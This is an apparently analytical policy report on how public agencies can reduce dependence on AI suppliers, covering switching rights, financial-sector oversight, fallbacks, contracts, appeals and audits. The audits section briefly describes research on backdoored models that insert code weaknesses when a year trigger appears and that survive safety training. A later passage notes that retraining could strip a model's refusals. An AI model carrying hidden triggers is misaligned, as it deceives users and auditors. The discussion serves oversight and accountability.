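Security agencies already recommend fallbacks for infrastructure. Utility Dive reports that guidance from the United States and six allied countries includes operational fail-safes among its four principles for using AI in the systems that run physical equipment.

In their December 2026 report for Carnegie, Pendleton and colleagues emphasize timing most. They recommend that American governments and businesses take the best practices for introducing other risky technologies into critical systems and apply them to AI now, because changing course later may be prohibitively expensive. Their example is utilities that began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. They also think the AI boom can cover the extra cost of resilience, but only for a limited time.

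Paying early makes sense for staff, since keeping experienced caseworkers is far easier than replacing them. But an agency that pays early also risks buying the wrong thing. A substitute designed around this year's claims system may be useless after the next redesign, so the agency also has to budget for rebuilding it.

Industry groups have made similar proposals. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* gives Congress and the administration 18 recommendations, based on roundtables with nearly 70 people. It mainly calls for American AI security policy to aim to keep physical systems running during an attack. Such a policy would help a utility keep operating if it lost its AI to hackers, but it wouldn't stop a supplier from doubling the price.

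### Being able to leave

To leave its supplier cheaply, an agency needs its files in a form another system can read, the instructions it has written for the AI, and the corrections its caseworkers have made. It also needs a few thousand old claims with known correct outcomes, so it can find out within days whether a new model is good enough. Storing all this costs very little, but somebody has to keep it up to date and make sure the supplier doesn't hold the only copy.

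#### The EU Data Act

Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has given cloud customers the right to switch providers. A customer can be required to give no more than two months' notice. The supplier then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days isn't technically feasible. In the meantime, it has to keep the service running and let the customer export their data. From 12 January 2027, it can no longer charge for the switch itself.

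The rules probably cover AI that a supplier runs in its cloud, although lawmakers wrote them mainly for storage and computing. They should make a planned departure easier. Amazon, Google and Microsoft dropped their fees for customers taking data out for good in early 2024, before the Act applied. But fees were only one obstacle to switching. Britain's competition authority found in 2025 that fewer than 1% of cloud customers switched supplier each year. Most of the £15 million that the benefits agency would spend on moving would go on engineers, security checks and retraining, and a ban on switching charges wouldn't reduce those costs.

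The Act also relies on the old supplier still operating. A right to leave in three months doesn't help an agency whose AI has suddenly stopped working, and the supplier doesn't have to hand over the model.

*EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft European Commission decision to bring Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds under the Digital Markets Act. The act places extra duties on companies that many businesses need to reach their customers.

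#### Several suppliers at once

An agency that divides its claims between suppliers every day doesn't need to start up a substitute, because every supplier is already deciding real claims. Engineers call this an "active-active" design. Form3, a British payments company, runs its services this way across several clouds, according to *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026).

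Each supplier has to keep enough spare capacity to cover for another. If there are $n$ equal suppliers and the agency wants to survive the loss of any one of them, it has to reserve this multiple of the capacity it normally uses:

$$\frac{n}{n-1}$$

To handle its full workload after losing any one supplier, an agency needs at least twice its normal capacity with two suppliers, one and a half times with three, and one and a third times with four. Extra suppliers therefore reduce the cost of spare capacity, but each one adds another contract, another security review and another set of mistakes for caseworkers to learn. Different models might also give different answers to two people with identical claims. Having several suppliers protects the agency only if they don't share a cloud provider or answer to the same government.

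### How Europe left Russian gas

Few countries have tried to leave an AI supplier, but Europe's exit from Russian gas shows what leaving a major supplier can take. According to the European Commission, the EU bought about 150 billion cubic metres of gas from Russia in 2021, or 45% of its gas imports. By 2023 this had fallen to 43 billion cubic metres, or 15%.

Europe had to replace Russian gas at a time it didn't choose. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Russian state-owned company Gazprom cut off one customer after another, and at the end of August it stopped the flow through its main pipeline to Germany. EU countries bought liquefied gas from elsewhere, burned more coal and used less energy. Germany opened its first floating import terminal that December, about ten months after deciding to build import terminals.

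The exit was very expensive. The European wholesale price of gas rose from around €20 a megawatt-hour in ordinary years to more than €300 in August 2022. By mid-2023, EU governments had set aside more than €500 billion to protect households and businesses from energy prices, according to the Brussels research institute Bruegel. That figure overstates the cost of leaving, because prices had begun to rise in 2021 and much of the money was a transfer from taxpayers to consumers. But it also omits a lot, such as the losses from factories that closed because they couldn't afford gas.

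Europe also did not stop buying Russian gas entirely. Russia's share rose again to 19% in 2024, when some buyers took more of its liquefied gas, and fell to about 13% in 2025. In January 2026, EU governments adopted a law to end the remaining imports, with final deadlines in autumn 2027. Meanwhile, the United States had come to supply more than half of the EU's liquefied gas. Europe has more sellers than in 2021, but it is much more exposed to decisions made in Washington.

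Lithuania, which once bought all its gas from Gazprom, prepared earlier and did better. It leased a floating gas terminal that opened in late 2014. Gazprom cut its price by about a fifth that May, before the terminal was finished. In April 2022, Lithuania became the first EU country to stop importing Russian gas. A credible substitute can therefore begin to pay for itself before anyone uses it, although Lithuanians had to pay for the terminal even in years when Gazprom's gas was cheaper.

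Switching AI systems should be quicker in some ways than switching gas suppliers, since it doesn't require building a port. But a replacement AI will interpret disability claims differently, whereas gas from Qatar burns the same as gas from Siberia. An agency also can't stockpile decisions on future claims the way a country stores gas for the winter.

### Overseeing the suppliers

A single bank can plan for the failure of its own supplier, but it can't see how many other banks use the same one, and it may be too small to demand answers from a company like Amazon. A regulator can collect this information and negotiate for all the banks. This is close to what Emerson called a coalition, except that the banks don't have to threaten to leave.

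#### The EU's rules for finance

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep registers of their technology contracts. European supervisors used these registers to decide which suppliers were critical (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). In November 2025 they named 19 companies, including the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM and Bloomberg (National Technology News, *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*).

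Supervisors now analyse each company's risks every year and can inspect its premises. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* puts the European authorities' staff for this work at about 30, fewer than two per company. National supervisors also join the inspection teams.

A company that withholds information or obstructs an inspection can face a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For the invented supplier with revenue of £13 billion, the maximum total would be about £65 million. Supervisors can't fine a company just for rejecting their advice, but they can publish its refusal. As a last resort, national authorities can order banks to stop using the service. That order would hurt banks that depend on the service, so the supplier may not believe the authorities would issue it.

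#### Britain's critical third parties

In Britain, the Treasury decides which suppliers are "critical third parties", and the Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA oversee them. These regulators can make and enforce rules, demand information and carry out investigations (HM Treasury, 2024). Critical suppliers must manage the risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed, especially during major incidents, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026).

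In July 2026 the Treasury named the British arms or affiliates of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle for oversight. On 17 November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3. As Wraight notes, the oversight covers only particular services to the financial sector, and the government expects the list to stay short.

Neither regime yet treats a specialist AI developer as critical, but that may change in the EU. Officials who met in Paris on 2 December 2026 expected DORA to bring such developers under direct supervision, according to *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (Business Quarter, 2026) and *EU-Aufseher erwarten direkte Finanzaufsicht für KI-Firmen* (Seyfferth, 2026).

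#### Costs and limits of oversight

Oversight is cheap for companies of this size. In the Bank of England's *Appendix 6* (2023), a cost-benefit analysis, British regulators estimated that each supplier would pay £660,000 to £930,000 to set up compliance and about £500,000 a year afterwards. They expected net benefits to the country of £5 million to £62 million a year. That range is wide because nobody knows how many failures the rules will prevent. The cost estimates are also uncertain, since only 12 companies gave usable answers to the regulators' survey.

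Regulators have not yet decided how to share out the cost of overseeing cloud providers. They are accepting views until 19 January 2027, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). In an earlier consultation, suppliers wanted to limit their costs, while financial firms wanted more information and accountability from them.

The regimes are too new to have a record of preventing failures, but Europe's incident reports suggest that they address a real problem. In the first year of data under DORA, third parties caused a third of ICT failures (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). The EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* gives a lower figure for a narrower category, with about one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks starting at a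 supplier. Even if suppliers never failed, banks would still have most of their incidents, and a bank that brought its AI in-house to avoid outside failures might have more of its own.

Foreign governments are harder to deal with. British and European regulators agreed in January 2026 to cooperate (Insurance Journal, *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU*, 2026), but neither can overrule an American export order. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, raise doubts about how much control European supervisors will have over American cloud companies, since the supervisors have designated only some of the companies' EU subsidiaries.

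Both regimes also cover only finance. A benefits agency may gain from a safer cloud, but no supervisor under these regimes will ask its supplier what would happen to claimants if the service failed. In the United States, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the government to designate the whole AI sector as critical infrastructure, according to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026). That would bring federal help against attacks on AI companies but do much less to protect customers from those companies.

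### Finding another source of AI

Open-weight models are usually the quickest alternative because an institution can download one today and keep it. Running it may not take many chips. If one chip takes five minutes per claim, the agency's 100,000 weekly claims would take 500,000 minutes, so about 50 chips running day and night would be enough. At £30,000 each, they would cost £1.5 million, plus servers, electricity and engineers. The agency would also have to replace the model every year or so and repeat its tests each time.

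#### Why chips can't replace a lost model

Governments often start by buying chips, which are easy to count, but chips can only run models their owner has. If the agency rents a closed model, the supplier keeps the trained parameters, so after a cut-off the country couldn't run that model even if it owned 100,000 chips. It would have to use an open-weight model or train its own, and training takes data, skilled engineers and months of work. The agency would then have to adapt its claims system to the new model.

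Chips do reduce other kinds of exposure. With them, a country can keep using open-weight models if foreign clouds refuse its business, and its researchers can train new models. But chips wear out and become outdated, so a country that can't import replacements gradually loses this protection.

#### Public computing and national programmes

Britain opened Isambard-AI, a £225 million public supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips, in 2025. The five biggest American technology companies would spend that much in about four hours at the rate forecasters expected for 2026. Isambard-AI is useful for research and could run models for many public bodies, but nobody could expect it to produce a rival to the best American models.

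Swiss universities took a more modest approach with Apertus, a language model they trained on a public supercomputer and released in September 2025. They published its parameters, training data and methods, so anyone can inspect it as well as run it. Few commercial suppliers allow both. Apertus was weaker than the best closed models at the time, but that may not matter if it is used as a fallback.

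British critics want their government to go further. Koopman (2026), in *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'*, reports a call for urgent investment in domestic companies. In *Labour warned UK at risk of foreign tech giants 'pulling the plug'*, Koopman also reports a warning that the government has "no plan" for what to do if the systems behind critical services are cut off from abroad. Planning is much cheaper than investment. A government could find out within a year which agencies would stop working and pay for substitutes in those, whereas a domestic AI industry might take a decade to build and still fail.

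Wraight reports that the trade body techUK takes another view, that sovereignty depends on control and choice. Its members include large foreign suppliers that stand to benefit from this view, but control and choice are still a sensible test of a domestic model. An agency that has to use the only British model has no more choice than one that has to use an American one.

#### When the supplier is your own government

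A national AI supplier protects an agency from foreign governments but gives the agency's own government more power over it. If a government runs the only AI that its courts, police and benefits offices can use, a minister who is losing a court case could give the judges a slower model, and an official could make the benefits system stricter in towns that voted for the opposition. With a foreign supplier, the minister would have to persuade the company to take part.

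Citizens can vote out their own government and take it to court, which gives them some protection that they lack against a foreign one. On Pettit's account, this makes their government's power less arbitrary. But a government could use the AI to weaken those checks. An independent body with its own budget, which ministers can't dismiss at will, would be a safer owner than a ministry. Many countries already run their central banks this way. But such independence also makes mistakes harder for voters to correct.

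Governments may gain similar powers without owning anything. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a clause that the British government proposed in October for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In Smith's reading, the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Britain could use this discretion to check that hospitals' AI was safe, but ministers could also use it to pressure a company they disliked. It therefore matters whether Parliament sets limits and courts can enforce them.

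### Sharing control

#### Contracts that limit a cut-off

Besides a say over changes and access to an arbitrator, the agency could ask its supplier for a year's notice before any withdrawal. It could go further and ask for escrow, which software buyers have used for decades. A neutral company would hold a copy of the model and release it to the agency if the supplier went bankrupt or broke the contract.

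Suppliers will charge for such terms because they would have to keep old models running on chips they could use for new ones. If the price rose by 5%, the agency would pay an extra £1.3 million a year. Few suppliers would put a frontier model in escrow at any price, since a thief who copied it would have their most valuable product. An agency might have more success asking them to put an older model in escrow, if it is still good enough for claims.

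Contracts normally excuse a supplier that is obeying the law, so none of these terms would have kept Fable 5 running in June 2026. A small agency may also be unable to get such terms unless it negotiates jointly with others.

#### Appeals

Appeals protect the people whose cases the AI decides, as long as the appeal panel doesn't rely on the same model. If 1% of the agency's decisions led to an appeal and one caseworker could hear 50 appeals a week, the agency would need 20 caseworkers for appeals, at £1.8 million a year. These caseworkers would also be useful if the AI were cut off, because they would be deciding difficult claims by hand all year.

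People can win appeals one at a time without the agency fixing the fault that led to them. From 2015, Australia's Robodebt scheme used a crude automated calculation, which didn't involve AI, to accuse more than 400,000 people of owing welfare money. Tribunal members ruled in 2017 that the method had no proper legal basis, but each ruling settled only one person's case, and the government kept using the method until late 2019. An appeal panel therefore needs the power to make the agency correct a fault and reopen every similar claim. Many people who are ill or frightened never appeal, so the agency also has to look for mistakes that nobody has complained about.

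#### Independent audits

Outside auditors can look for such mistakes by running test claims through the model. As a rough guide to the price, British regulators estimated that an expert review of a critical supplier would cost the supplier about £1.1 million. An audit goes out of date when the supplier changes the model, so the contract should require a new test after each important change. Auditors who want to be hired again have a reason to be lenient, so it helps if a regulator chooses them.

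Auditors may still miss deliberately hidden behaviour. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. An auditor who didn't know the trigger could have tested such a model and found nothing wrong.

#### Dividing authority over the most capable systems

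The greatest danger with the most capable AI systems may be that one person or office can redirect them. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose dividing authority among several levels and bodies, as a federal constitution does, with checks among people, the state, enterprises and the AI systems themselves. They object to regulating AI only as a product or as infrastructure, because such rules often apply after the important design choices have been made and do little about who holds power.

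A developer might need approval from an outside board before it changed the model that an army or a court uses, so that no executive, general or minister could change it alone. Waiting for approval delays urgent fixes, and a faulty model could wrongly refuse thousands of claims before the board meets. One solution is to let either the developer or the board restore the previous approved version immediately, but require both to agree to a new one. Dividing authority in this way fails if the same government appoints everyone who has to agree.

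#### Rules that a model follows

A developer can also train a model to refuse to help anyone seize power. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, which it uses to train Claude, forbids Claude to assist any attempt to take extreme and illegitimate control over a society, its military or its economy. The reasoning is similar to that in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that seizures of power have needed, and to refuse as a soldier might, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Claude should judge whether power is legitimate by how someone gains it, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they act openly.

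A model's refusal to help overthrow a government restricts customers very little, since hardly any of them want such help. However, a model could misjudge a real crisis. If a president refused to leave office after losing an election and the army moved to enforce a court's order, a model might mistake the army's action for a coup and refuse to help the lawful side.

The main objection is that a supplier can rewrite its own rules. Anthropic tells Claude to refuse illegitimate requests, even from Anthropic, but also not to undermine legitimate efforts to correct or retrain it. Someone who controlled the training could therefore remove the refusal and then make the request. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's general-access models, so a specialised model for a government might follow different rules. Anthropic says it has internal mechanisms to stop its official channels from misusing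 Claude, but customers have to take this largely on trust.

It would be better to make retraining visible and hard for one person to carry out alone than to block it entirely, which would also block corrections. Outside auditors could compare the model in use with the published rules, and retraining could require the consent of several people who answer to different bodies. If the supplier can change a rule only in public and after notice, soldiers, officials and voters have time to object.

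### A checklist for the benefits agency

The invented agency could begin with these questions:

| Question | Answer today | Next step | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many claims can staff decide by hand? | 20,000 of the 100,000 a week | Have staff take turns at manual work | £0.9 million |
| How quickly can it replace its AI? | 12 weeks, by an untested estimate | Set up an open-weight substitute and time a switch | £3 million |
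| Could one cloud or government stop both systems? | It has only one system | Run the substitute on the agency's own machines | Included above |
| Can it take its files, corrections and test claims with it? | Only some of them | Save a full copy every month | Very little |
| What can the supplier change alone? | The price, the model and the notice period | Negotiate limits and an arbitrator | £1.3 million |
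| Can an appeal correct more than one case? | No | Let the panel reopen similar claims | Depends on the faults it finds |
| Who outside can test the model? | Nobody | Pay for an independent audit | £1.1 million |

The steps that cost money would come to £6.3 million a year, nearly two thirds of what the agency saves by using AI. If it can afford only one of them this year, it should set up the substitute and test it. If the test shows that the switch really takes five weeks, the agency should stop letting caseworkers go until it has found out why.
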